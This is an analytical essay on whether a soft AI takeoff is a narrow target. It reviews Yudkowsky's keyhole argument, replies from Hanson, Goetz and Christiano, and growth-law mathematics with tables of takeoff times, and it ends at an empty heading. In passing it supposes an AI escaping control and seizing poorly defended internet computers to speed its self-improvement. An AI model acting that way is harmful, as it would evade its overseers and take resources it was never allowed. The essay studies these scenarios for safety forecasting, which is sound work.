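# Is Soft Takeoff a Small Target? The Mathematics of Growth in Self-Improving AI

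## Recursive self-improvement and the meanings of hard and soft takeoff

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do some or all of the research that produces better AI systems, so progress in AI affects the speed of further progress. "Takeoff" is the period in which this process might take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff takes hours to months, too fast for people to respond, while a soft takeoff is slow enough for people to follow. In *Hard takeoff* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that a self-improving AI will almost certainly either stall or explode, and that soft takeoff is a narrow "keyhole" between the two.

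The pace of takeoff matters because it determines how much people can correct along the way. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that a gradual takeoff lets developers test systems slightly below human ability and gives governments time to get involved. If takeoff is sudden, he writes, people have to develop the methods for keeping a powerful AI safe before it exists, without a chance to try them out.

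The underlying idea is much older than the dispute. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought human survival depended on building the first such machine early, and he called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He declined to guess what principles later machines would devise.

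More recent writers use the term more loosely. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord applies "recursive self-improvement" to laboratories where humans still do almost all the work as well as to ones where AI does everything. His definition covers an AI that edits its own files, an AI that builds an entirely new successor, and loops that fizzle out. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun in a small way. Ord's examples include AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, and wrote code for newer AI systems.

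Good's argument does not determine the pace of improvement, because it leaves open how much better each machine is than the last and how long each design takes. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. The chain never ends, but capability never reaches 22 per cent above its starting level. If every machine instead achieves a 10 per cent gain, capability passes ten times the starting level at the twenty-fifth round. That takes about six months if a round lasts a week, and 25 years if a round lasts a year. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), accordingly treats Good's thesis as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself.

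### Growth laws and their shapes

The usual tool for such questions is a differential equation, which gives the speed at which a quantity changes and leaves the quantity itself to be worked out. Write A for the level of AI capability and t for time. The simplest rule that captures the feedback makes the speed depend only on the level already reached:

dA/dt = f(A)

The left side is the rate at which A rises over time. On the right side, the function f gives that rate for each level of A, so choosing f means choosing a growth law. Given f and a starting level, we can trace the whole path of A by calculating the rate, moving A forward by a small step at that rate, and repeating.

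The philosopher Nick Bostrom described much the same relation in words in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the online reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort going into improvement) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to make the system smarter). When a system improves itself, both depend on A. A more capable system supplies more effort, but it has probably also used up the easiest improvements, so f rises or falls depending on which effect is stronger.

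A savings account is enough to show the three basic shapes. Say the balance doubles in the first year.

If the owner pays in the same sum every year and the bank pays no interest, growth is linear and the doubling time lengthens. The first doubling takes one year, the second two, the third four, and the fourth eight. If the bank pays a fixed rate of interest, growth is exponential and every doubling takes one year. If the interest rate rises in proportion to the balance, growth is hyperbolic and the doubling time shrinks from a year to six months, then three months, and so on. Growing about a thousandfold (ten doublings) takes 1,023 years for the linear account, ten years for the exponential one, and about 17 hours less than two years for the hyperbolic one.

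Those shrinking doubling times add up to exactly two years, so the hyperbolic balance passes every finite number before the two years are over. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity. Futurists have used the word for various pivotal moments in technology, often with a mystical flavour, but in this literature it means only that a modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field thinks capability will do this. Modellers expect the equation to stop matching reality before that date, just as an exponential stops matching a population that has run out of room. I think that is the right way to read the models, and it weakens them less than one might suppose, because a hyperbola that fits for only a short time could still fit across many orders of magnitude of capability.

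Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a singularity, though. Suppose a balance takes a year to double, then half a year, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. The total time grows without limit as the doublings continue, so the balance is finite on every date, even though it eventually outgrows every exponential. Ord argues that economics-inspired models have missed this kind of growth because their usual equations go directly from exponential growth to growth with a singularity.

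### What people mean by "soft"

Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) because he repeatedly pressed people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff and found they meant something different from what he had assumed. Much of the confusion comes from conflating how long the takeoff lasts, whether it contains jumps, and the shape of its growth curve.

The plainest way to distinguish hard from soft takeoff is by duration. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In the glossary at LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, a soft takeoff lasts years or decades and a hard one minutes, days or months. Bostrom's moderate category therefore includes both a three-month takeoff, which LessWrong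 calls hard, and a five-year takeoff, which it calls soft. Bostrom measures from when a machine matches a representative human adult to when it far exceeds the combined ability of humanity, but AI Impacts points out that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous.

Other writers use "soft" to mean continuous. In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the best-known defender of gradual takeoff. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarizes Christiano's position as "soft takeoff", a continuous ramping up of investment and capability. Yudkowsky expected something more like the atomic bomb, which a country either has or does not have, with no slightly worse version beforehand to serve as a warning.

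A path without jumps can still be very steep. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares it to Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the points a millimetre away, but that doesn't make the mountain safe to ski down. He was discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from 20 per cent of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The LessWrong writer Raemon goes further in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. He weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish at an earlier date than a sharp one, because AI would already be speeding up AI research along the way.

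In 2018 Christiano tried to make "slow" precise by predicting "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" that would come "before the first 1 year interval" in which it doubles. He also predicted an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, as Alexander notes, so even the slow scenario has the economy growing about 19 per cent a year before growth speeds up further.

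The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff is easy to meet. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that world output is the sum of AI and human output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that doubling starts, AI output is about 1 per cent of human output and the total is just over one unit. Ordinary growth in human output is enough to make those four years a complete doubling. The criterion therefore classes the takeoff as slow, even though AI goes from about 1 per cent to three quarters of world output in five years.

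Hyperbolic growth can also meet the criterion. An economy whose doublings last eight years, then four, then two, then one meets it easily, yet in the model its output becomes infinite one year after the one-year doubling ends. Where doublings shorten by a constant ratio, a path fails only if each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before. The criterion is a good test for sudden changes of pace, but it gives little information about whether growth will run away afterwards.

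Christiano's test also measures output, which may lag well behind what AI can do. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on Davidson's approach, separates capabilities takeoff speed (how quickly AI improves around human level) from impact takeoff speed (how quickly its effect on the world increases). Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's test because of this gap. He argues that regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years but have no such power over an AI that has escaped control, so the economic statistics could look ordinary until very late. According to Alexander, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

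The remaining sense concerns the shape of the growth curve. Alexander at one point describes slow takeoff as a "gradual exponential curve", which suggests a contrast with growth faster than exponential. But the shape depends on the units. An AI whose effective IQ triples every year is growing exponentially, but on a scale that counts triplings it is growing linearly. It reaches any given ability on the same date whichever scale is used. Alexander also uses the IQ example to argue on Yudkowsky's behalf that, at the same rate of progress, going from 5 to 15 in a year might earn a paper in a third-tier journal, while going from 66 to 200 in a year would transform society.

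An AI that reaches human level and then doubles in capability every week has a soft takeoff in the continuous sense, because its path has no jumps, and in the exponential sense, because its doubling time never shrinks. But it is about a thousand times as capable after ten weeks, which makes the takeoff hard by the LessWrong definition. If its output rose in step with its capability, it would fail Christiano's criterion too. Growth can also be hard in its mathematical form and still be slow for a long time. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 work Ord describes, modelled population and productivity over the past million years as hyperbolic growth, which heads for a singularity. For nearly all of that period, growth was too slow for anyone alive to notice.

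Yudkowsky's keyhole is a claim about how long an AI takes to rise from human level to far superhuman, which depends on the shape of the growth law and the speed of each round of improvement. It raises two questions. The first is how many of the growth laws that a self-improving AI might follow would produce that rise in years or decades, rather than in months or less, or never. This is a mathematical question, although "how many" needs care when there are infinitely many candidates. The second is how likely real AI development is to follow one of the laws that take years or decades, which depends on evidence about AI research. Those laws could form a narrow band and still be the likely ones if something in the process keeps development within it.

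## The argument that growth will either stall or explode

Yudkowsky made his claim in the first days of December 2008, during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published the debate as a book. Scott Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected something like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which each invention builds on the last. Growth could still be very fast under this more gradual view. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Hanson suggested that the world economy might double every week to a month after the next transition. According to Yudkowsky, most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local", the idea that one AI could race ahead of everyone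 else. So most of the direct attacks on the keyhole came from readers in the comments.

Yudkowsky's argument has five premises:

1. So far, whatever has driven progress has itself stayed roughly constant. Natural selection improved brains, and human brains, which hardly changed after that, built up knowledge and technology.
2. An AI that rewrites itself ends this arrangement. A quantity that used to follow a curve over time, y = F(t), now sets its own speed: dy/dt = F(y).
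3. A growth law folded in on itself like this either runs out of improvements quickly or runs away.
4. Only a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength avoids both outcomes.
5. Nothing in the process selects that law, so AI will almost certainly miss it.

Yudkowsky takes his evidence about constant optimisers from evolution and history. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and a human brain does not need a hundred times the computing power of a chimpanzee's. He concludes that brains improved at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. Human brains then stayed much the same while technology grew exponentially or a little faster. If constant optimisers achieved this much, he would not expect an optimiser that improves as it works to progress at a speed that happens to suit people.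 That would require the growth curves to change drastically just after the present.

His example of the new arrangement is an AI writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This would be an ordinary task for a human programmer, but if the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory, it can install the better one and tackle the next task with an improved mind.

He also describes self-improvement that stalls. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on its own code, but it gains perhaps 50 per cent in speed once and never improves again. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, revised some of its own rules of thumb, and the new rules made a few more revisions before the process stalled. Yudkowsky expected most early AIs to stall in this way until human programmers had improved them enough for the self-improvement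 to continue.

### Bonds and chip engineers

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky explains the folding with a story about a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, but spends the $500 too. His total earnings after t years are now $100,500t instead of $100,000t, which is still linear growth because he has used past earnings to raise his income only once.

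Yudkowsky tests for a real feedback loop by imagining that $10,000 falls from the sky. If the friend buys $100 of bonds every year regardless, the windfall doesn't change his later income. If he always invests half of any money he finds, at 5 per cent, he earns an extra $250 a year from then on and can invest part of that too.

Suppose the friend starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the coupons. His holdings y follow dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y, so after t years he has 100,000·e^(0.04t) dollars. His holdings double about every 17 years and reach about $739,000 after 50 years.

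This is a folded growth law, and it neither stalls nor explodes. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because the bond market keeps the interest rate fixed however rich the friend becomes, and he can ask what would keep it fixed for an AI. But it does show that folding alone doesn't produce the two extremes. The result depends on the curve that goes in:

| Curve before folding | Rule after folding | Growth after folding |
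|---|---|---|
| y = log t | dy/dt = log y | A little faster than a straight line, if y starts above e |
| y = √t | dy/dt = √y | y = t²/4 |
| y = t | dy/dt = y | Exponential |
| y = t² | dy/dt = y² | Infinite at a finite date |
| y = e^t | dy/dt = e^y | Infinite at a finite date |

None of these stalls. Growth stops altogether only if F falls to zero at some level of y, as it does for the compiler once it has made its one improvement. The square root is sublinear, but its folded version grows as t²/4 and overtakes √t after about two and a half units of time. Yudkowsky's comment to Hanson that the folded version will be slower than the original if returns are sublinear is therefore wrong if taken literally. A rise from 1 to 1,000 along t²/4 takes about 61 units of time, which is 61 years if the unit is a year and two months if it is a day.

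Yudkowsky's other example concerns Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, which he takes to happen every eighteen months. Let R be the research curve, which gives the speed of computers after a given amount of research time. In our world R is exponential, so (leaving out constants) the speed after time t is e^t. Now suppose that the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design, along with the rest of the economy. Faster chips make the engineers think faster, so more research time passes for them in each calendar year. If y is the research time they have experienced, it passes at the speed of the current chips, and that speed is R(y):

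dy/dt = e^y

Rewriting the equation as e^(−y) dy = dt and integrating both sides gives y = −ln(C − t), where the constant C depends on the starting point. Chip speed is e^y, or 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite at time C. If each chip generation takes eighteen months of the engineers' own time and they upgrade only when it is finished, the calendar intervals are eighteen months, nine months, four and a half months and so on, adding up to 36 months. If their speed rises continuously, it becomes infinite sooner, after about 26 months.

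Yudkowsky then added a bottleneck. Suppose that in our world chips would stagnate from 2020 to 2030 before a breakthrough. The engineers running as software would also need ten years of thought to reach it. But if they started at human speed in 2008, after eight doublings they would be running 256 times as fast, so the stagnation would last about two weeks for everyone else.

Yudkowsky said that the scenario was not at all realistic and that it left out the interesting part, smarter minds rather than faster ones. He wanted it to show the difference between engineers who run on the chips they design and engineers who only use them. Giving the software engineers chips from six doublings ahead would immediately speed up progress by a factor of 64. He guessed that giving Intel's human engineers chips from ten years ahead might shorten the doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen.

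Jed, a commenter who had run an AI laboratory in Intel's process engineering area, disagreed with that guess. He said that chip designers depend on physical simulations, whose quality usually depends on the available computing power. He estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster, though he conservatively assumed no gain in developing the manufacturing process, which requires many physical experiments. Yudkowsky replied that he had had no idea how heavily the engineers relied on such simulations.

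Jed's correction weakens the premise that past progress had a constant optimiser. If computers already speed up the design of computers, then the observed Moore's Law is partly a folded curve. The table shows that folding a straight line gives an exponential, so the curve underneath Moore's Law could be much gentler than an exponential. Folding the observed law again would therefore count some of the feedback twice. Running the engineers themselves on the chips would still be a big change, but we can't infer its size from the historical curve.

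### The replies of 2008

Phil Goetz, a reader who had worked on AI software for DARPA (the US military's research agency), called the keyhole the most important and controversial claim in the argument and wanted better support for it. Yudkowsky had written that he didn't believe any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, because real development would include jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls that recursion would amplify. Goetz replied that Yudkowsky should then say he didn't know what would happen, since someone who can't predict the curve can't accept a takeoff lasting an hour or a day and rule out one lasting six months. Goetz accepted that explosive growth might be probable, but wanted equations with specific numbers before he would believe it was almost inevitable.

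Yudkowsky replied that predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit Earth. A gravitational keyhole is a small region of space where Earth's pull would bend an asteroid's path so that it hits the planet on a later pass. He wrote that his whole analysis amounts to saying that the AI "will not hit the human timescale keyhole". People think their keyhole is the whole universe, he continued, because it is all they have experienced, but most of the universe is far too cold or too hot to live in. The wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* quotes this reply at length.

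Yudkowsky is right that you can measure a target without knowing where the projectile will go. But astronomers can measure the Apophis keyhole because they know the law of gravity, and they can estimate the chance of a hit because they know roughly where the asteroid is. Yudkowsky had no equation for the growth of an AI and no list of the laws it might follow. The comparison with temperature has a similar weakness. Livable temperatures are rare across the universe, but much less rare on rocky planets at a moderate distance from a star. Likewise, how rare we should expect human-paced growth to be depends on what we already know about AI research.

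Goetz also objected that the keyhole is convincing only if the process contains no negative feedback, meaning anything that pushes back harder as growth speeds up. Yudkowsky asked him for a plausible example other than diminishing returns, which Yudkowsky thought history had nearly ruled out. His own example from human economies was bureaucracy, which expands whenever times are good enough that nobody objects strongly. He said an AI would not have this problem because bureaucracy grows out of human stupidity and conflicting incentives. He also asked why an AI wouldn't just get rid of anything that slowed it down.

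Goetz thought that this underestimated both diminishing returns and complexity. He argued that knowledge compounds only while it keeps spreading into new fields, and that work on a single problem, such as faster chips, gives logarithmic returns, so a steady output needs exponentially growing resources. He also thought that societies and machines grow to the limit of the complexity they can handle, so a smarter system also faces problems that are hard for it. Another reader, John, pointed out hard limits, such as the maximum error-free capacity that Claude Shannon proved every communication channel has. Yudkowsky accepted that limits exist but said that they don't matter if they are far above human level.

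His question about removing the obstacle is a good reply to the objection about bureaucracy, but Jed's account of Intel includes a harder case. An AI can abolish paperwork, but it cannot make a physical experiment take less time just by deciding to. Yudkowsky can still reply that an AI could improve its software first and leave the chip factories for later, which he made part of his scenario in 2013.

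Hanson objected to the word "recursion" in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. If it means accelerating growth, he wrote, it is an open question whether any given scenario is recursive. If it means a loop in which each factor helps the next, it is an open question whether the loop accelerates, because some do not. A simple example is two laboratories that each make progress at a rate equal to the square root of the other's total progress. If they start level, each one's total grows as t²/4. With t in years, their growth rate falls from about 20 per cent a year after ten years to about 10 per cent after twenty, even though they help each other the whole time.

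Yudkowsky answered that he meant neither of these things. By "adding a recursion" he meant replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y), and he agreed that most AIs would not take off, because the result can sit in a bottleneck for a billion years if F is flat. Hanson then asked how Yudkowsky could call the inventor Douglas Engelbart, whose computer tools were meant to help people build better tools, "not recursive enough" if the replacement is something you either make or don't. Yudkowsky proposed checking whether giving a system much more or much less computing power changes its progress tremendously or only slightly. Hanson objected that he couldn't see how to draw that line outside a very simple model. His objection was fair, because if a self-improving AI can have a little feedback or a lot, the argument needs a reason why intermediate amounts are unlikely.

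A later reader objected that m can take any value in dy/dt = m·y, that no value is special, and that no line separates fast growth from slow, and suggested estimating m instead. A thousandfold rise takes a hundred years if m is about 0.07 per year and one year if m is about 6.9, with values in between giving intermediate times. Growth over one to a hundred years is therefore possible across a hundredfold range of m and doesn't require an exact value. But the objection assumes that growth is exactly proportional to y. A defender of the claim that soft takeoff is a small target can reply that proportional growth is the special case, and that growth under a slightly stronger or weaker law will diverge from it.

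A week later, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky gave his own reason for expecting takeoff to be either very fast or very slow. He called it an "antiprediction", meaning a forecast that sounds startling but comes only from not favouring the small range of outcomes that people find familiar. He wrote that any AI that takes off at all will probably do so in fewer than 10^15 or more than 10^19 sequential steps on a two-gigahertz processor, because the region between them isn't a very wide target. Such a processor would take about six days to perform 10^15 steps and about 160 years to perform 10^19.

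He described this as a "pretty naive" version of the story. On the scale he used, which runs from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe, the gap covers four factors of ten out of about 61, or about 7 per cent. A takeoff in that gap is therefore unlikely under his assumptions, but it is far from requiring "exactly right" returns. In a comment on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2012), a repost of the piece, DanielLC pointed out that the reasoning supports only "less than a week or more than a century", and that choosing "less than a week" takes further evidence. Yudkowsky's answer, in the original post, is that an AI that needs a century will lose to another that needs less time.

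He also argued that an AI might not stay in the band even if it started there. For example, an AI that would need fifty years to make all its planned changes might take over poorly defended computers on the internet. In a pessimistic case, he thought, ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast. That would cut the fifty years to five, which is a soft takeoff by LessWrong's definition. He expected the AI to speed up further because every later improvement would run on all of the new hardware, but that depends on how much each improvement adds.

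### The 2013 report and after

By 2013 Yudkowsky had turned the claim into an open research problem. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* sets out three positions on the returns to cognitive reinvestment, using a number k borrowed from nuclear reactors. Here k is roughly how many further improvements one improvement leads to. If k is below one, there is an "intelligence fizzle", and if it is slightly above one, there is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the economy. If k is well above one and each round is quick, there is an explosion. Yudkowsky attributes the middle view, roughly, to Hanson. The argument he gives for it is that world output has grown about exponentially for decades, and that no single AI will contribute much compared with billions of people.

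His argument for the fizzle assumes that an AI that does an amount of work w gains log(w) in performance. If it adds that gain to w and tries again, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. Starting from w = 1,000, the first result is 6.908, and every later one rounds to 6.915.

The sequence settles so quickly because each round starts again from the original 1,000 units and adds only the latest result. If the AI's output instead accumulates across rounds, performance never stops rising, but it takes about 78,000 rounds to double. That is 1,500 years at one round a week, which is effectively a stall, but nine years at one round an hour. The same logarithmic returns can therefore produce a stall or a human-paced rise, depending on whether work accumulates and how long a round takes.

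The report also includes a warning that undercuts part of the 2008 argument. After listing historical processes with very different growth curves, Yudkowsky writes that reality did not draw these curves from a barrel, and that counting past cases of a favourite curve doesn't show that AI will follow it. He is talking about historical examples, but the same applies to possible growth laws. If the law for AI isn't drawn at random either, the fact that most possible laws lead to a stall or an explosion doesn't make human-paced growth unlikely.

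Yudkowsky instead argues that any regular increase in difficulty that prevents an intelligence explosion would also have kept human engineers from making exponential progress in computer technology, which history contradicts. He says it would be a "miraculous irregularity" for difficulty to jump just as AI starts doing the research. This is a better argument than counting curves, but it assumes that the human effort behind Moore's Law was roughly constant, and he himself notes that Intel invested exponentially more researcher-hours and money over time. He replies that computing power grew faster than the investment did. This shows that extra effort was still productive, but not that a fixed number of engineers would have achieved exponential progress.

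His own remarks on Intel also bear on whether anything would make growth follow a human-paced law. In the 2008 comments he suggested that Moore's Law might be steady because customers value each doubling about equally, so Intel spends only what it takes to reach the next one. In a 2013 footnote he again imagined Intel adjusting its research spending to match the industry's expectations while the underlying difficulty varied. The company would then be keeping progress on a human schedule by adjusting its effort. An AI working without people might have no reason to do the same, but a business that pays for AI research and sells the results might.

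In 2013 Yudkowsky kept the two-way split in a softer form. He wrote that any particular self-improving mind should either hit a bottleneck or break through into a fast explosion. Minds that make slow, steady progress would lie on the border between the two. He wrote that this border "need not be wide", without saying how wide, and that any mind inside it would be moving towards the explosion. He did allow more time to get from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence, which he thought might take "months or years, or days or seconds". In 2008 he had defined "fast" as weeks or hours. He also repeated that slow AIs don't matter much, because other projects will keep starting until one of them improves faster. This competition favours the fastest method that people find, but if that method takes five years, so does the takeoff.

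He made a related claim about the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. In a Facebook post that *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* reproduces, he wrote that the result that would have surprised him most was a match won with three games instead of four or five, because DeepMind was unlikely to have made exactly enough progress for an even fight. AlphaGo won four games to one. He said that AI had been roughly as good as the best human players for about a week in late January. The example shows how briefly a program can stay near human level in one game, but human engineers, not AlphaGo, were doing the research. A program can pass through human level in a week even when the field takes decades to reach it.

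Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagreed in their 2021 debate. The wiki page contrasts the narrow window with the view that mathematical models of takeoff typically produce a soft one, which the page's writer loosely attributes, from memory, to Christiano and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris.

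## The growth exponent and how long growth takes

In 2008 Phil Goetz asked for equations with specific numbers in them. The usual place to start is a power law:

dA/dt = c·A^p

The rate constant c sets the overall speed, and the growth exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. Each time A doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 2^p. At p = 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. At p = 0.5 it improves about 1.4 times as fast, at p = 0 it improves at the same speed, and when p is negative it improves more slowly.

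The growth exponent p can be fairly high even if improvements get harder to find. In Bostrom's terms, suppose the effort put into improvement grows as A² and the difficulty grows as A. The speed of growth is effort divided by difficulty, so p = 1 and growth is exponential.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the power law natural and convenient, but also a very specific choice. Laws that are not powers of A can behave differently as A goes to infinity. For a limited rise in A, the power law is a reasonable approximation as long as p stays roughly constant.

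### Solving the equation

To find how long a rise takes, divide it into small steps. A step of size dA takes a time equal to dA divided by the speed at that level, so the total time is the sum of dA/(c·A^p) over all the steps. Set A = 1 at the start and call the target M, so that M = 1,000 means a thousandfold rise. Adding up the steps, which means integrating A^(−p) from 1 to M, gives

t = (M^(1−p) − 1) / ((1 − p)·c)

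for every p except 1. At p = 1 the sum is a logarithm, and t = ln M / c.

Turning these formulas round gives A as a function of time, and the result depends on which side of 1 the exponent lies.

If p is below 1, A = (1 + (1−p)·c·t)^(1/(1−p)), so capability grows as a power of time. At p = 0 it grows in a straight line, and at p = 0.5 it grows as the square of time. Ord's table of growth laws also includes p = 0.999, where A grows roughly as the thousandth power of time, and p = −1, where it grows as the square root. None of these curves ever levels off, but growth can become too slow to matter in practice. At p = −1, a thousandfold rise would take about 720,000 years if capability initially grew at a rate of one doubling a year.

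If p equals 1, A = e^(c·t), which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time.

If p is above 1, A = 1 / (1 − (p−1)·c·t)^(1/(p−1)). The expression 1 − (p−1)·c·t falls steadily to zero at a finite date, when A becomes infinite.

The constant c is easier to think about as a doubling time. Let D be the time that A would take to double if it kept its initial growth rate, so that c = ln 2 / D. The singularity then arrives at

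t* = D / ((p−1)·ln 2)

The savings account whose interest rate rises with its balance is the case p = 2. Its first doubling takes one year, but its growth speeds up during that year, so D is longer, about 1.39 years. Dividing 1.39 by ln 2 (about 0.69) gives two years, which is also the sum of its shrinking doubling times.

### Shape and speed

The exponent determines whether the doubling time lengthens, stays constant or shrinks, but calculating how long growth takes also requires the initial doubling time, D. Every time in the model is proportional to D, so a process that starts out doubling every day follows the same curve as one that starts out doubling every year, but 365 times as fast.

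Johansen and Sornette (2013), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, draw the same distinction for p above 1. They write the exponent as 1 + δ and point out that any positive δ, however small, leads to a singularity. The date of the singularity depends on the starting level, so mathematicians call it "movable".

A small early difference in speed can therefore greatly change the date when output becomes infinite. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fitted a power law with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, then used it to simulate alternative histories. Twenty simulated economies began with the same output, $1.6 billion. In one, output became infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it was still finite in 5000 CE.

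The next table gives my calculation of how long a thousandfold rise takes if capability starts out doubling once a year. The formula is t = (D/ln 2) × (1,000^(1−p) − 1)/(1−p), or D × ln 1,000 / ln 2 when p = 1.

| Exponent p | Time for a thousandfold rise | Doubling time at the end of the rise | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 years | 32 years | None |
| 0.7 | 33 years | 7.9 years | None |
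| 0.9 | 14 years | 2 years | None |
| 1 | 10 years | 1 year | None |
| 1.1 | 7.2 years | 6 months | After 14.4 years |
| 1.5 | 2.8 years | 12 days | After 2.9 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 9 hours | After 1.4 years |

Adding up the doubling times is a quick way to check these figures. At p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 1.195 years, and each later one takes √2 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings take 89 years in total, which is right for 1,024-fold growth rather than 1,000-fold.

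Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge condition because it requires p to be exactly 1. If p is lower, growth eventually falls behind every exponential, and if p is higher, growth ends in a singularity. But these differences can take a long time to become large. With a one-year starting doubling time, growth at p = 1.001 becomes infinite after about 1,440 years, and it completes a thousandfold rise less than two weeks before exponential growth does. Growth at p = 0.999 has no singularity and completes the same rise less than two weeks after exponential growth does.

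Ord warns that feedback loops are extremely sensitive to small differences near these borderlines, so rough measurements there can't settle how a process will end. That is a serious problem for predicting whether growth will run away in the long run. It matters much less for predicting how long a particular rise takes, because that time changes smoothly as p crosses 1. Raising p from 0.9 to 1.1, a fairly large change, only halves the time from 14 years to 7.

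### The width of the human-timescale band

Suppose that "human timescale" means a thousandfold rise takes between 2 and 20 years. These numbers are arbitrary, but they are close enough to what people mean by soft takeoff for a first measurement. With a starting doubling time of one year, the rise takes 20 years at p = 0.82 and 2 years at p = 1.72, so the human-timescale band is about 0.9 wide. Exponential growth (p = 1) is inside the band, and p can fall by 0.18 or rise by 0.72 from there before the rise becomes too slow or too fast.

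So soft takeoff does not require an exact exponent, even though keeping the doubling time constant forever does. Capability would take years to rise a thousandfold under a range of exponents, including some that give a singularity soon afterwards.

The band moves when the starting speed changes:

| Starting doubling time | Exponent for a 20-year rise | Exponent for a 2-year rise | Width of the band |
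|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.72 | 8.21 | 6.5 |
| 1 year | 0.82 | 1.72 | 0.90 |
| 1 month | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 1 week | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 1 day | −0.27 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

The value 1.72 appears twice because a 20-year rise from a ten-year doubling time is the same problem as a 2-year rise from a one-year doubling time. Exponential growth is in the band only if the starting doubling time is between about 73 days and two years.

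The last row is the most favourable to Yudkowsky. If an AI starts out doubling its capability every day, exponential growth increases that capability a thousandfold in ten days. For the rise to take years, p has to be close to zero, so that the AI's growing ability hardly speeds up its own improvement. That would be strange for an AI that rewrites itself, and Yudkowsky would have good reason to call it unlikely. But the band would still be 0.39 wide, which is far from a single exact value.

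His claim therefore depends heavily on how fast self-improvement starts. If AI systems gradually take over research from people, self-improvement should start at roughly the pace of human research, and D would be measured in months or years. If a breakthrough suddenly lets software do in a day what used to take a research team a year, D could be much shorter. The exponent alone can't settle this disagreement about what happens when AI takes over the work.

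The band also depends on the size of the rise. Starting from a one-year doubling time, it runs from −0.27 to 1.49 for a tenfold rise and from just under 1 to 1.72 for a millionfold rise. The lower edge moves much more because most of the time in slow growth passes near the top of the rise, so a higher target adds many years. When p is well above 1, most of the time passes near the bottom, so a higher target adds very little time. The value of p also depends on the unit in which A is measured, so the width of 0.9 applies to only one way of measuring capability.

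The total time also doesn't show how quickly a rise ends. At p = 1.5, the thousandfold rise takes 2.8 years, which is inside the band, but the first tenfold gain takes almost two years, the second takes seven and a half months, and the third takes 72 days. People who had adjusted to the first stage might be unable to respond to the last one. If soft takeoff also requires every tenfold gain to take at least six months, the upper edge of the band falls from 1.72 to about 1.33, leaving it about 0.5 wide. The band still includes exponential growth and mildly hyperbolic growth.

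### Christiano's criterion as a condition on p

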